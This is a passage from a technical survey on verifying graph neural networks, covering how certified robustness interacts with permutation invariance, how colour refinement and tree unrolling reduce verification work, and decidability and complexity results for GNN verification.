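The proof fails without equivariance because P^T f(PG′) can then differ from f(G′). For example, the plain network with output e₁₂ + 2e₁₃ + 3e₂₃ gives 4 on the path 1-2-3 but 5 when node 3 is in the middle. Suppose it answers "yes" when the output is at least 4.5. If no edge changes are allowed, the network is robust on the path 1-2-3 in the ordinary sense, since there is only one graph to check. It is not robust in the new sense, because putting node 3 in the middle changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

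Some certified defences for GNNs have this problem even though they are built from invariant networks. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides a graph's edges into groups, runs a GNN on each group, and returns the majority answer. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group and therefore at most one vote, so a large majority guarantees robustness. About 70% of node predictions were correct and provably robust to 200 edge changes, and about 60% of graph predictions were correct and provably robust to ten.

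A hash function uses the numbers of an edge's two end nodes to assign the edge to a seemingly random group, so renumbering the nodes can move many edges at once. Suppose the hash puts edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4 and 1-4 in group A, 1-3 in group B and 2-4 in group C, and each GNN votes "yes" if its group has exactly one edge and "no" otherwise. On the path 1-2-3-4, the groups have three, zero and zero edges, so all three votes are "no". Changing one edge can alter only one vote, which certifies the answer for r = 1. But if the same path is renumbered as 3-1-4-2, each group has one edge and all three votes are "yes".

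The certificate is still correct for a fixed numbering, which may be enough for a social network with permanent account numbers, but a molecule's atoms have no permanent numbers. Hashing the end nodes' features instead of their numbers would restore invariance, but changing one node's features could then move all its edges to other groups. If all nodes had the same features, every edge would land in one group and the vote would give no protection.

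In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) use the same hashing to defend against changes to the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also measures structural changes by counting the edges that appear in only one of two graphs with numbered nodes. By that measure, the two four-node paths are still six changes apart.

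### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify a network without analysing its weights. It makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Similar inputs produce similar collections of noisy copies, so the share of copies that give each answer cannot differ much between them. If the most common answer must still come from more than half the copies after every allowed change to the input, the smoothed classifier is robust to those changes.

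Proposition 2 applies to the smoothed classifier only if smoothing preserves the network's symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that it does if the original network, the noise and the voting rule are all equivariant. Voting separately at each node is equivariant. The noise is equivariant if relabelling the nodes before adding noise gives each graph with the same probability as relabelling them afterwards.

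Noise meets this condition if it follows the same rule for every pair of nodes. In their main experiment on edges, Schuchardt and colleagues delete each existing edge with probability 0.8 and add each missing one with probability 0.001. The chance that the path 1-2-3-4 keeps only its middle edge and gains no new ones is 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.999³, or about 0.128. The chance is the same for the path 3-1-4-2, because only the numbers of kept, deleted and added edges matter.

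A rule that never deleted edges at node 1 would break the symmetry. It would always keep one edge of the path 1-2-3-4 but two edges of the path 3-1-4-2, so the two inputs would produce different mixtures of noisy graphs.

In practice, the vote shares are estimates. For node classification, Schuchardt and colleagues use 1,000 noisy copies to choose an answer and a million to certify it, and the certificates hold with 99% confidence. Only the exact vote shares are symmetric, so two runs that draw different noise can disagree when the vote is close, even if the nodes have not been renumbered.

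The same approach works for rotations. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, and normally distributed noise on the atoms' positions preserves this symmetry. Schuchardt and colleagues certified a GNN that predicts these forces. The average bounds on the change in its predictions were 2 to 13 times smaller than its average test errors. However, these bounds cover only tiny measurement errors, because they allow the atoms' positions to change by at most 2 femtometres, roughly 50,000 times less than a typical distance between bonded atoms.

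### Different costs for insertions and deletions

Adding an edge may be harder for an attacker than deleting one, or the reverse. Earlier certificates either forbade a type of change or counted each such change as 1 toward the attacker's budget. Schuchardt and colleagues extend them to other weights, set separately for adding an edge, deleting an edge, and switching a yes/no feature on or off. If adding an edge counts as 4 and deleting one counts as 1, an attacker with a budget of 4 can add one edge or delete four.

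Most of the extended methods must find the most damaging set of changes within the budget. This is a *knapsack problem* in which each item is a change, with a value (the damage to the prediction) and a cost. When there are only two different costs, dynamic programming solves it exactly by building up the best solution one node at a time. A faster relaxation allows fractions of a change and gives an upper bound on the damage. By Proposition 2, the result covers all graphs within the corresponding weighted edit distance.

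The experiments use two networks of research papers, Cora-ML with 2,708 nodes and Citeseer with 3,327, and two collections of small graphs, PROTEINS and MUTAG. They measure *certified accuracy*, the share of predictions that are both correct and provably robust. Raising a cost can only shrink the set of allowed graphs, so some increase in the true share of robust predictions is expected, and the informative result is which cost makes a difference.

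On the citation networks Citeseer and Cora-ML, certified accuracy depends mainly on the cost assigned to insertions. For feature changes on Citeseer, a two-layer GNN had a certified accuracy of 6.6% at edit distance 25 when insertions and deletions both cost 1. This rose to 23.4% when insertions cost 4, which reduces the maximum number of insertions from 25 to six. Raising the cost of deletions had no noticeable effect. Smoothing gave the same pattern for edge changes on Cora-ML.

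Schuchardt and colleagues take this as a sign that insertions are more effective at changing predictions. The difference may also arise partly because there are far more edges to insert than to delete, as only 0.14% of the entries in Cora-ML's adjacency matrix are nonzero.

The pattern did not hold on PROTEINS, where the task is to classify whole graphs. At the same budget, certified accuracy was 61.2% when deletions cost 4 and insertions cost 1, but 55.6% when the costs were swapped. The two tasks also used different GNNs, so the reason is unclear.

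A loose method can hide such differences. On the paper networks, bounds from interval arithmetic showed no noticeable effect when either cost rose alone. On Cora-ML, these bounds certified nothing beyond edit distance 10, while a tighter relaxation certified predictions at distances above 50.

### How much invariance can add to a certificate

In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) proved that a certificate for an invariant classifier extends to every relabelled, shifted or rotated copy of the inputs it covers. They call this an *orbit-based* certificate. It works for any symmetry that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, but they tested it on point clouds, which represent a shape as a list of points, and did not apply it to renumbered graphs.

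Invariance can substantially enlarge the set of changes a certificate covers. If a classifier ignores a shape's position, the certificate covers shifts of the whole shape by any distance. If it ignores rotation, a verifier can rotate the changed shape back before measuring the difference. In one test, Schuchardt and Günnemann added small random changes to handwritten digits and 3D models and then rotated them. With an ordinary smoothing certificate, the share of correct, provably robust cases fell almost to zero at a rotation of two degrees. With the orbit-based certificate, that share hardly changed with the angle.

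Invariance might also make a smoothing certificate stronger in another way. The certificate has to hold for every classifier that could have produced the observed vote share, and requiring invariance leaves fewer such classifiers. For shifts, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the orbit-based certificate is already the best possible, so this adds nothing. For rotations, the best possible certificate is strictly stronger than the orbit-based one. In one artificial case, it covered changes of size 0.73 instead of 0.4, but on the rotated digits and 3D models, it certified no cases that the orbit-based certificate had missed.

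They do not derive a best possible certificate for permutations. A small calculation shows that such a certificate could be stronger for graphs too. Suppose a graph has three nodes without features and a single edge 1-2, and the noise flips each of the three node pairs with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the network outputs "yes" on 85% of the noisy copies, and the attacker adds the edge 1-3.

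Without invariance, the worst network outputs "yes" whenever the edge 1-3 is absent. That edge is absent from 80% of the original graph's noisy copies but only 20% of the changed graph's. To reach 85% on the original graph, the network also outputs "yes" on a quarter of the copies that have the edge. It then outputs "yes" on only 20% + ¼ × 80% = 40% of the changed graph's copies, so the certificate fails. The orbit-based certificate also fails, because no renumbering of the nodes brings the two graphs closer than one edge apart.

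An invariant network can respond only to the number of edges, since that determines a three-node graph up to relabelling:

| Edges in the noisy copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 12.8% | 57.6% | 26.4% | 3.2% |
| Edge 1-3 added | 3.2% | 26.4% | 57.6% | 12.8% |

The worst-case invariant network outputs "yes" on all copies with zero or one edge and on just over half of those with two. It therefore outputs "yes" on 85% of the original graph's copies and about 61% of the changed graph's copies. Since 61% is still a majority, the change provably cannot alter the answer.

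This advantage disappears if every node has different features and the noise changes only edges. In that case, no two different noisy copies of the graph are relabellings of each other, so invariance places no extra restriction on the votes. Large networks of papers, where each paper has many features, are probably close to this case.

### When the right answer should change

All these guarantees assume that renumbering the nodes leaves the correct answer unchanged, and Schuchardt and colleagues list the need to know this beforehand as a limitation. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate proves something undesirable. For example, it would guarantee that the word graphs of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same answer about who was bitten. Rotation raises the same problem for handwritten digits, so Schuchardt and Günnemann merged the classes 6 and 9, which a rotation-invariant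 classifier can't be expected to distinguish.

The objection is weaker for graphs, because whoever stores the data usually knows whether the node numbers mean anything. If they do, each node's number can be included as a feature. For example, if each word's position is a feature, "dog" has position 1 in one sentence and 3 in the other, so the two graphs are no longer relabellings of each other and an invariant network can tell them apart.

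Two graphs separated by a small edit distance can have different correct answers. If the task is to decide whether a graph is connected, deleting edge 2-3 from the path 1-2-3-4 should change the answer. A certificate that the network's answer stays the same under any single edge change to this path would therefore prove that the network is wrong about one of the two graphs. Ordinary robustness has the same problem, and choosing the node numbering that minimizes the distance does not remove it.

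*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests this risk on problems where one can prove whether an edit changes the answer. A graph transformer, a network in which nodes can exchange information without being neighbours, often changed its answer when the researchers attached material that provably did not affect the correct one. Training it to ignore such additions reduced these errors on 16-node graphs without lowering its accuracy, but also made it respond less to additions that should have changed the answer. Running the ordinarily trained network block by block removed all the observed errors without this side effect, so the task does not require a tradeoff between ignoring irrelevant additions and responding to relevant ones.

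## Reducing verification to trees of neighbours

An earlier example needed six checks to cover every choice of a three-node graph and a target node in it, with all features equal to 1. For one layer of the toy message-passing network, three checks are enough, one each for target nodes with zero, one and two neighbours, because the layer gives each node 1 plus its number of neighbours. For example, the middle of a path and any node of a triangle both get 3, although no relabelling turns a path into a triangle.

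A second layer separates more nodes. Isolated nodes then have the value 1, the ends of a single edge 4, the ends of a path 5, the middle of a path 7 and the nodes of a triangle 9, so there are five checks. Adding more layers never leads to a sixth check, because a node of the empty graph and the isolated node of a one-edge graph both receive no messages, so every network gives them the same output.

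### Colour refinement

*Colour refinement*, or the 1-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, finds the nodes that message passing treats alike. Each node starts with its features as its colour. In each round, its new colour is a pair consisting of its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours:

c₀(v) = features of v,

cₜ₊₁(v) = (cₜ(v), multiset of cₜ(u) over all neighbours u of v).

The procedure stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes. This takes fewer than n rounds on a graph with n nodes. Schwarzentruber notes that the final groups can be computed in time proportional to (nodes + edges) × log(nodes), so the procedure is practical even for large graphs.

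On the path 1-2-3-4-5 with equal features, with simple names for the colours, it gives:

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | white | white | white | white |
| 1 | red | blue | blue | blue | red |
| 2 | red | green | blue | green | red |

In round 1, the ends have one white neighbour and the other nodes have two, so the ends become red and the others blue. In round 2, nodes 2 and 4 each have a red and a blue neighbour, while node 3 has two blue ones, so node 3 gets a different colour from nodes 2 and 4. A third round doesn't split any of these groups.

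The theorem that connects this to GNNs is as follows:

*If two nodes have the same colour after t rounds, every message-passing network gives them the same vector after t layers, whatever its weights. The nodes may belong to different graphs.*

The proof is by induction on t. At t = 0, the colours are the features, which are also the network's starting vectors. Suppose that the statement holds for t, and that u and w have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the definition of the new colour, u and w had the same colour after t rounds, so they have the same vector after t layers. Their neighbours' colours form the same multiset, so we can pair each neighbour of u with a neighbour of w that has the same colour. By the induction hypothesis, the two nodes in each pair have the same vector. The order-free summary of the neighbours is therefore the same for u and w, so the layer computes the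 same new vector for both.

Nodes with different colours can still get the same vector, for instance if all the weights are zero. But Schwarzentruber cites a theorem of Martin Grohe showing that, for every n, some GNN gives different vectors to any two nodes with different final colours in a graph of at most n nodes with 0/1 features. A verifier therefore has no coarser grouping that is safe for all weights.

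### One check per colour

Within one graph, a verifier needs to compute only one vector per colour, so a hub with six identical leaves needs two vectors instead of seven. Across graphs, if a property concerns one node's output after k layers, a verifier needs to check only one allowed graph and target for each colour that a target can have after k rounds. The property's condition may also depend on the target's features, because the colour determines them, but not on the number of nodes in the graph, which the colour may not determine.

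A whole-graph network usually sums its final vectors over the nodes. Two graphs with the same number of nodes of each colour therefore get the same output, even if they are not relabellings of each other.

Equal colours do not make edge changes interchangeable. In a graph made of a separate triangle and square, where all nodes have equal features, all seven nodes have the same colour. Deleting an edge of the triangle creates a node whose two neighbours have no other neighbours, but deleting an edge of the square does not. A GNN can detect the difference, so a robustness verifier must check both deletions. Residual symmetry avoids this problem because an automorphism moves the edges along with the nodes.

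### Unrolling a graph into a tree

Sälzer and Lange use the same locality to verify a network on infinitely many graphs at once. They unroll the graph around a target node into a tree. The root is a copy of the target, and its children are copies of the target's neighbours. Every later node gets a child for each neighbour of its original, except the one already copied as its parent. For a network with k layers, the tree stops at depth k.

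Unrolling a triangle to depth 2 gives a five-node path with the root in the middle. After two toy layers the root has the value 9, the same as each node of the triangle. The ends of the path have one neighbour each, while the triangle's nodes have two, but this difference would only affect the root after a third layer.

Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) prove the general statement by induction in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*. A tree node at depth j has the same vector as its original up to layer k − j, so the root, at depth 0, matches its original through all k layers. Below the root, a node's vector may differ from its original's after layer k − j, but the difference would take j more layers to reach the root, so it cannot affect the root's output at layer k.

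Sälzer and Lange's procedure works for properties that combine a maximum degree d, linear constraints on the features of nodes within a fixed distance of the target, and linear inequalities on the target's output. It sets the maximum tree depth to the larger of that distance and the number of layers in the network, then lists the finitely many tree shapes up to that depth in which no node has more than d neighbours.

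Once the tree's shape is fixed, so is the set of vectors each node adds up. The GNN then becomes an ordinary feed-forward network that takes the features of all the tree's nodes as input. An existing method for such networks decides whether some allowed features give an output that meets the condition. Such an output is reachable exactly when the answer is yes for at least one shape.

If the one-layer toy network runs on graphs with maximum degree 2 and features between 0 and 2, the root can have zero, one or two children, and its output is x₀, x₀ + x₁ or x₀ + x₁ + x₂. The largest possible value is 6. Checking these three cases proves that no node's output exceeds 6 in any such graph, whatever its size.

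This method gives no false alarms because every tree it checks is itself an allowed graph. It could give false alarms if the property allowed only triangles. A two-layer tree for a triangle contains two copies of each of the root's neighbours, and the feed-forward verifier could give the copies different features, which is impossible in a triangle. The verifier would need added constraints to keep the copies equal.

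### Counting the tree shapes

Suppose d = 3. The root can have up to three children, but every other node already has a parent and can have at most two. In a tree of depth 2, each child of the root has zero, one or two leaves below it, so there are three kinds of child. The root can have no children (1 way), one (3 ways), two (6 ways) or three (10 ways), for a total of 20 shapes. If the order of the children mattered, the total would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40.

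At depth 3 there are ten kinds of child, and the same calculation gives 1 + 10 + 55 + 220 = 286 shapes. If the order of children mattered, there would be 13 kinds of child and 2,380 shapes.

| Depth | Nodes in the largest tree | Shapes | Shapes if order mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 22 | 286 | 2,380 |
| 4 | 46 | 52,394 | 6,162,160 |

The last two columns show that order-free summaries save a factor of 8 at depth 3 and 118 at depth 4. Some duplicates remain among the features of interchangeable leaves, but ordering constraints like the earlier ones can remove them.

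Sälzer and Lange call their algorithm naive, and its purpose is to show that the problem is solvable. It might be usable for small molecules, since a carbon atom has at most four neighbours and a maximum degree of 4 gives 70 shapes at depth 2. It is infeasible for social networks, since a maximum degree of 100 gives about 9 × 10^58 shapes at the same depth.

### No algorithm for whole graphs

If a GNN gives one output for the whole graph and the graph can be arbitrarily large, verification can be impossible. Sälzer and Lange prove that no algorithm can decide, for every GNN of this kind, whether some graph gives the output 0. Their proof starts from *Post's correspondence problem*, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general.

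The puzzle gives a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below. The task is to lay tiles in a row, using each as often as desired, so that the top and bottom spell the same word. For example:

| | Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | aab | b | ba |
| Bottom | aa | abb | bb |

The row 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb on both lines. Some sets of tiles have no solution, and no algorithm can decide for every set whether a solution exists.

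Sälzer and Lange turn each set of tiles into a GNN that outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The graph encodes the solution in three chains of nodes. The first chain spells the top word, with one node per letter, and the second spells the bottom word in the same way. Edges join letters at the same position in the two words. The third chain has one node per tile, joined to the two letters where that tile's words begin. The features record each node's letter, chain and position, along with other bookkeeping.

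Each node then checks a list of rules about its own features and the sums of its neighbours' features. A node at position p in the middle of a chain, for instance, checks that the positions of its two neighbours in the chain add up to 2p, as p − 1 and p + 1 do. ReLU can express such rules. The formula

ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1))

is 0 if x ≤ m and positive otherwise, and two such formulas together test for equality.

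The network adds up these penalties over all rules and all nodes. No penalty is negative, so the total is 0 only if every node satisfies every rule. The network also uses sums over the whole graph to check that each chain has exactly one start and one end, and that its number of nodes equals the position of its last node. This rules out stray loops, whose nodes might otherwise pass all the local checks. An algorithm that could decide whether the output 0 is reachable would therefore solve Post's problem, so no such algorithm exists. A small change to the network gives the same result for robustness properties.

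Limiting the graph's degree or the network's depth doesn't help, because the proof still works for graphs of degree 4 and uses a network with a single message-passing layer. With one layer, a tree of depth 1 determines each node's vector. But the whole-graph output also depends on how often each tree occurs, and the trees must fit together into one graph. A solution to the puzzle can be arbitrarily long, so no finite list of trees covers all the graphs.

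Limiting the number of nodes restores decidability, because there are then finitely many edge patterns, and each gives a verification problem for a feed-forward network. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to robustness around one known graph.

Sälzer and Lange remark that verifying a single node's output also becomes impossible if a property can require some node to be joined to all the others. Such a "master" node can collect every other node's penalties through ordinary message passing, so its own output can replace the whole-graph sum. Its degree grows with the graph, which violates the tree procedure's assumption of bounded degree. Unrolling still gives the right output, but the number of possible trees is infinite.

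### Translating a network into logic

When a network's values cannot grow, a different approach works without a limit on the degree. The *truncated ReLU* replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn and Schwarzentruber, 2023) translates GNNs with this function into a logic called K#.

A formula of K# is true or false at a node. Its basic statements are yes/no features, such as p for "this atom is oxygen", and linear inequalities between counts. The expression #φ is the number of neighbours where the formula φ is true, and 1_φ is 1 if φ is true at the node itself and 0 otherwise. For example, #p ≥ #q means that at least as many neighbours satisfy p as q. Nunn and Schwarzentruber point out that first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", cannot express this comparison.

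The translation is simplest when the features are 0 or 1 and the weights are whole numbers. Every total is then a whole number, so the truncated ReLU returns 1 if the total is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Each entry of a node's vector is therefore 1 if a particular formula φ is true at that node and 0 if it is false. In the next layer, 1_φ stands for the node's own entry and #φ for the sum of that entry over its neighbours.

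Suppose the first layer subtracts 1 from the number of oxygen neighbours and truncates the result. Its value is 1 exactly when #p ≥ 2. If the second layer sums these values over the neighbours and truncates again, its formula is #(#p ≥ 2) ≥ 1, or "some neighbour has at least two oxygen neighbours". This is true at a carbon atom that carries a nitro group, because the nitrogen next to it has two oxygen neighbours. The formula has as many nested counts as the network has layers.

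Verification now becomes a question of *satisfiability*: is there a graph with a node at which a given formula is true? To check that this network accepts every atom with an oxygen neighbour, one asks whether

(#p ≥ 1) and not (#(#p ≥ 2) ≥ 1)

is satisfiable. It is, since a carbon atom joined to a single oxygen atom makes it true. That graph is a counterexample to the property. If the formula were unsatisfiable, the property would hold on all graphs of every size and degree.

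### Deciding satisfiability

The algorithm for K# builds a tree from the root down. It cannot choose the counts independently because, for instance, #p + #(not p) always equals #q + #(not q), since both sides count all the neighbours. Nunn and Schwarzentruber therefore sort the possible neighbours by which of the counted formulas they satisfy. A whole-number variable represents the number of neighbours with each combination. The algorithm calls itself to find which combinations can occur at a node, sets the variables for the others to 0, and checks whether the remaining linear inequalities have a whole-number solution.

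With n counted formulas there are 2^n combinations, and the original algorithm can take exponential time even with a subroutine that solves the whole-number problems instantly. Schwarzentruber's lecture notes describe an improvement that relies on the fact that if there is any solution, there is one that uses at most 2n log₂(4n) combinations. For 20 counted formulas, that is at most 252 combinations out of 1,048,576. The algorithm can guess these combinations and examine them one at a time, so it never has to hold the whole tree in memory.

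This places the problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. The running time may still be exponential. Benedikt and colleagues prove that satisfiability for GNNs with truncated ReLU is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. If the number of layers is fixed in advance, it is NP-complete. They report that Nunn, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard independently proved a very similar PSPACE result for whole-number weights.

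Benedikt and colleagues also allow fractional weights. If M is a common denominator of the weights, every value after t layers is a multiple of 1/M^t between 0 and 1, so there are finitely many possible values and each can have its own formula. The argument fails for irrational weights, because a layer that multiplies one neighbour count by √2 and subtracts another can produce infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

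Truncation thus replaces the degree limit that Sälzer and Lange use. A node may have any number of neighbours, but Benedikt and colleagues show that if the network accepts some node of some graph, it also accepts the root of a tree whose size has a computable limit.

### How the assumptions change the answer

Small changes to the network or the allowed graphs can make the problem much harder or unsolvable. The table covers graphs of unlimited size. *Decidable* means some algorithm always gives the right answer, and *NEXPTIME* is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a guessed solution in exponential time. In a one-way network, messages travel only one way along directed edges. A global sum adds up the vectors of all nodes in the graph and feeds the result into each layer.

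| Network | Graphs and features | Verification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, output for one node | degree at most d, real features | decidable | Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU, output for the whole graph | degree 4 is enough, whole-number features | undecidable | Sälzer and Lange |
| Truncated ReLU, output for one node | any degree, 0/1 features | PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues |
| ReLU, output for one node, one-way | any degree, 0/1 features | NEXPTIME-complete | Benedikt and colleagues |
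| ReLU, output for one node | undirected, any degree, 0/1 features | undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues |
| Truncated ReLU with a global sum | undirected, any degree, 0/1 features | undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues |

The fifth row matters most in practice because ordinary ReLU and undirected edges are common choices. With both and no degree limit, even a single node's output is impossible to verify in general. Schwarzentruber sketches a proof in which the target and its neighbours represent a whole graph, much like Sälzer and Lange's master node. The target can collect a total from all its neighbours and send it back to each of them. In a one-way network, the target cannot send the total back, which helps to explain why that case remains decidable.

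The last row shows that truncation is not enough once each layer has a global sum. The proof uses *Hilbert's tenth problem*, the problem of deciding whether a system of equations has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve in general. The sizes of groups of nodes represent the unknowns. To express 6 = 2 × 3, the formula requires each node in a group of two to have three neighbours in a group of six, and each node in the group of six to have exactly one neighbour in the group of two. A global count ensures that the number of neighbours, three, equals the size of a third group.

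The direction of the edges matters here too. Benedikt and colleagues left open the one-way case with a global sum, but Schwarzentruber's notes state that the corresponding extension of K# is NEXPTIME-complete on directed graphs, and credit the result to Chernobrovkin and colleagues.

### Networks with a fixed number of bits

A deployed network cannot store arbitrarily large or precise numbers, which makes some of the unsolvable problems solvable. Sälzer and colleagues prove that verifying a quantized GNN is PSPACE-complete for both ordinary and truncated ReLU.

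They consider properties with linear inequalities on the target's features and on its output. One of their examples is a graph neural network that detects bots among social network accounts. The property is that every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute gets a bot score of at least 0.6, whatever the rest of the social network looks like.

Sälzer and colleagues write the whole GNN as one logical expression and search for a counterexample from the target outwards. Since each number has only finitely many possible values, the algorithm can guess the value of every part of the expression. For a sum over neighbours, it guesses how many neighbours there are and what each one contributes, then checks that each neighbour can produce its value. They implemented a prototype in Python.

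The PSPACE result depends on several assumptions:

- The network sums over neighbours and has no global sum.
- An algorithm can check each addition, multiplication and activation in memory polynomial in the number of bits.
- The size of the input grows with the number of bits itself, so a 32-bit format contributes 32 to it and not just the two digits of "32". Sälzer and colleagues justify this by noting that the computer has to store all the bits anyway.

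The algorithm does not need a limit on the number of neighbours, but it is simplest when the limit is small, as in chemistry, because it can then keep all the neighbours of one node in memory at once.

Chernobrovkin and colleagues add the global sum. Verification remains decidable, but its complexity rises from PSPACE-complete to (co)NEXPTIME-complete, where "co" refers to the question with yes and no exchanged. With exact numbers and undirected edges, the same addition made the problem undecidable. The encoding of Post's problem also depends on exact numbers, because it stores each letter's position as a feature and a fixed number of bits cannot represent every position in a long enough word.

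## Properties that name nodes or ask identical nodes to differ

A verifier is useful only if the answer to its question depends on the trained weights. Invariant and equivariant networks ignore node numbers, so for some properties that are easy to write down the answer does not. "Impossible to express" can mean three different things here:

- A property *loses its names* if, for every invariant network, it means the same when "node 3" becomes "some node" or "any node". The user should rewrite it.
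- A property is *settled in advance* if every invariant network satisfies it, or every one violates it, whatever the weights. The user can drop it.
- A demand is *unmeetable* if the task really calls for it but no invariant network can satisfy it. An unmeetable demand is also settled in advance, but the user can't simply drop it, so the model or the system around it has to change.

### Names that drop out

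Suppose a classifier scores whole graphs, and the property is "the score is at least 10 whenever node 3 is the hub of a four-node star". If all features are equal, the star has four numberings, one for each number the hub can have. An invariant classifier gives all four the same score, so the property holds exactly when every four-node star scores at least 10, whichever node is the hub. By the reduction theorem, any condition on a whole-graph output can likewise be restated without naming nodes.

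The numbers still show which mentions refer to the same node. "Node 3 is the hub and node 3's feature is above 5" becomes "the hub's feature is above 5". Changing the second "node 3" to "node 1" gives "some leaf's feature is above 5".

Suppose the user wants a score of at least 10 when node 3 is the hub and below 10 when node 4 is the hub. These two cases are the same graph with different numbering, so an invariant classifier gives them the same score and violates at least one requirement. If the numbers are arbitrary, the user has no reason to keep both requirements. If node 3 is always a server and node 4 always a printer, the requirements are sensible, but no invariant classifier can meet both until the node features record which machine is the server and which is the printer.

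An invariant function can satisfy a list of demands exactly when, for each graph, at least one output value is allowed under every numbering. For example, "at least 10 with node 3 as hub" and "at most 12 with node 4 as hub" are compatible, because any score from 10 to 12 satisfies both. This test is also exact for GNNs if all nodes in a graph have different features. Fereydounian and colleagues prove that GNNs can then compute any function that respects renumbering, provided that their layers may use arbitrary functions. If some nodes share the same features, a GNN may be unable to satisfy even compatible demands.

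Every permutation-invariant network gives the same output for two numberings of the same graph, so this property is worth checking only for the deployed program, where rounding can make the outputs differ.

### Order and "the first node"

If a graph neural network has one output per node, renumbering the nodes reorders the outputs to match. If the allowed set also contains every numbering of each of its graphs, every node is node 1 in some numbering, so "node 1's output is at least 2" means "every node's output is at least 2". For reachability, "node 1's output can exceed 20" means "some node's output can exceed 20".

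Properties that compare nodes by number are even more restrictive. An equivariant network satisfies "outputs never decrease as the node number increases" only if all nodes within each graph have equal outputs, because the property must also hold after reversing the numbering. No equivariant network satisfies "node 2 always scores higher than node 1", because swapping the two numbers reverses the comparison.

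In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) illustrate their method with a property of this kind. Two unconnected nodes each have a feature between 0 and 1, and the second node must always score higher than the first. They prove this for a small plain network, which has separate weights for its two inputs. A GNN could not satisfy the property, because swapping the nodes' features, say 0.2 and 0.7, would also swap their scores.

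### Naming a node in a known graph

A property can safely name a node if the graph is fixed and the name only picks out an output or an input range. On the path with features 1, 2, 4, one such property is "node 3's value stays at 6 while node 1's feature varies from 0 to 2". Here "node 3" is just short for "the end with feature 4". The toy network satisfies this property because node 3 gets 4 + 2, but a network with other weights might not.

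The buses of a power grid, where lines, generators and loads connect, have permanent identities, and the grids in NNV3's tests have fixed wiring. A property can therefore name a bus, as in "the predicted voltage at bus 7 stays within 5% of normal". But an equivariant network can't treat bus 7 differently just because it is bus 7. Suppose bus 7 supplies a hospital, and bus 12 has the same features and an equivalent position in the grid. The network must give both buses the same output unless the operator adds the hospital to the features.

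The distance from each node to node 1 is also unmeetable for a network that doesn't receive node numbers. Fereydounian and colleagues prove that, with the same feature matrix for all graphs, a GNN can compute this distance if and only if node 1's feature differs from every other node's. A single mark is therefore enough. Give the marked node the value 0 and all others 100, and let each layer replace a node's value by the smaller of its own value and its lowest neighbour's value plus 1. On the path 1-2-3-4, the values change as follows:

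| Layer | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Giving nodes 1 and 2 the same mark does not work, because the paths 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-3-4 then both have marks on the left end and its neighbour. An equivariant network gives the left end the same value in both paths, but that value should be 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

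### Identical nodes get identical outputs

Some demands fail without mentioning any node number. Call two nodes identical if an automorphism moves one to the other. The theorem is:

*An equivariant network gives identical nodes the same output.*

For the proof, let P be an automorphism, so that PAP^T = A and PX = X. Equivariance then gives

f(A, X) = f(PAP^T, PX) = P f(A, X).

Rearranging the outputs by P therefore leaves them unchanged, so every node has the same output as the node P moves it to. The proof uses only equivariance, so more layers, more training or a different equivariant design cannot make these outputs differ.

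Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, trace the general result to Pierre Curie's 1894 principle that an effect has at least the symmetry of its causes. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, show that the effect can have more symmetry than its causes in networks that process three-dimensional shapes. For a flat shape with four equal arms, some types of internal feature cannot record how far the shape has turned about its axis. If a network uses only those types, training cannot change whether it satisfies a property that depends on that angle.

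By the theorem, no equivariant network can satisfy "exactly one of two identical jobs is selected". The two jobs get the same score, so a network that selects every job whose score reaches a threshold selects both or neither. Choosing edges for a spanning tree (a set of edges that connects all nodes without forming a loop) fails in the same way on a triangle with equal features. The three edges are interchangeable, so an equivariant network selects all or none of them, but a spanning tree needs exactly two.

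Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *When GNNs meet symmetry in ILPs*, for GNNs that predict solutions to integer programs. Take the program "minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1", where each variable is 0 or 1. The best solutions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a GNN with one node per variable must give both variables the same value. Rounding then gives either (0, 0), which violates the constraint, or (1, 1), whose sum is twice the minimum. About 32% of the problems in MIPLIB, a standard collection of real-world programs, have some symmetry. In the bin-packing problems that Chen and colleagues generated, 420 variables fall into an average of 14 groups of interchangeable variables, so the GNN can output at most about 14 different values.

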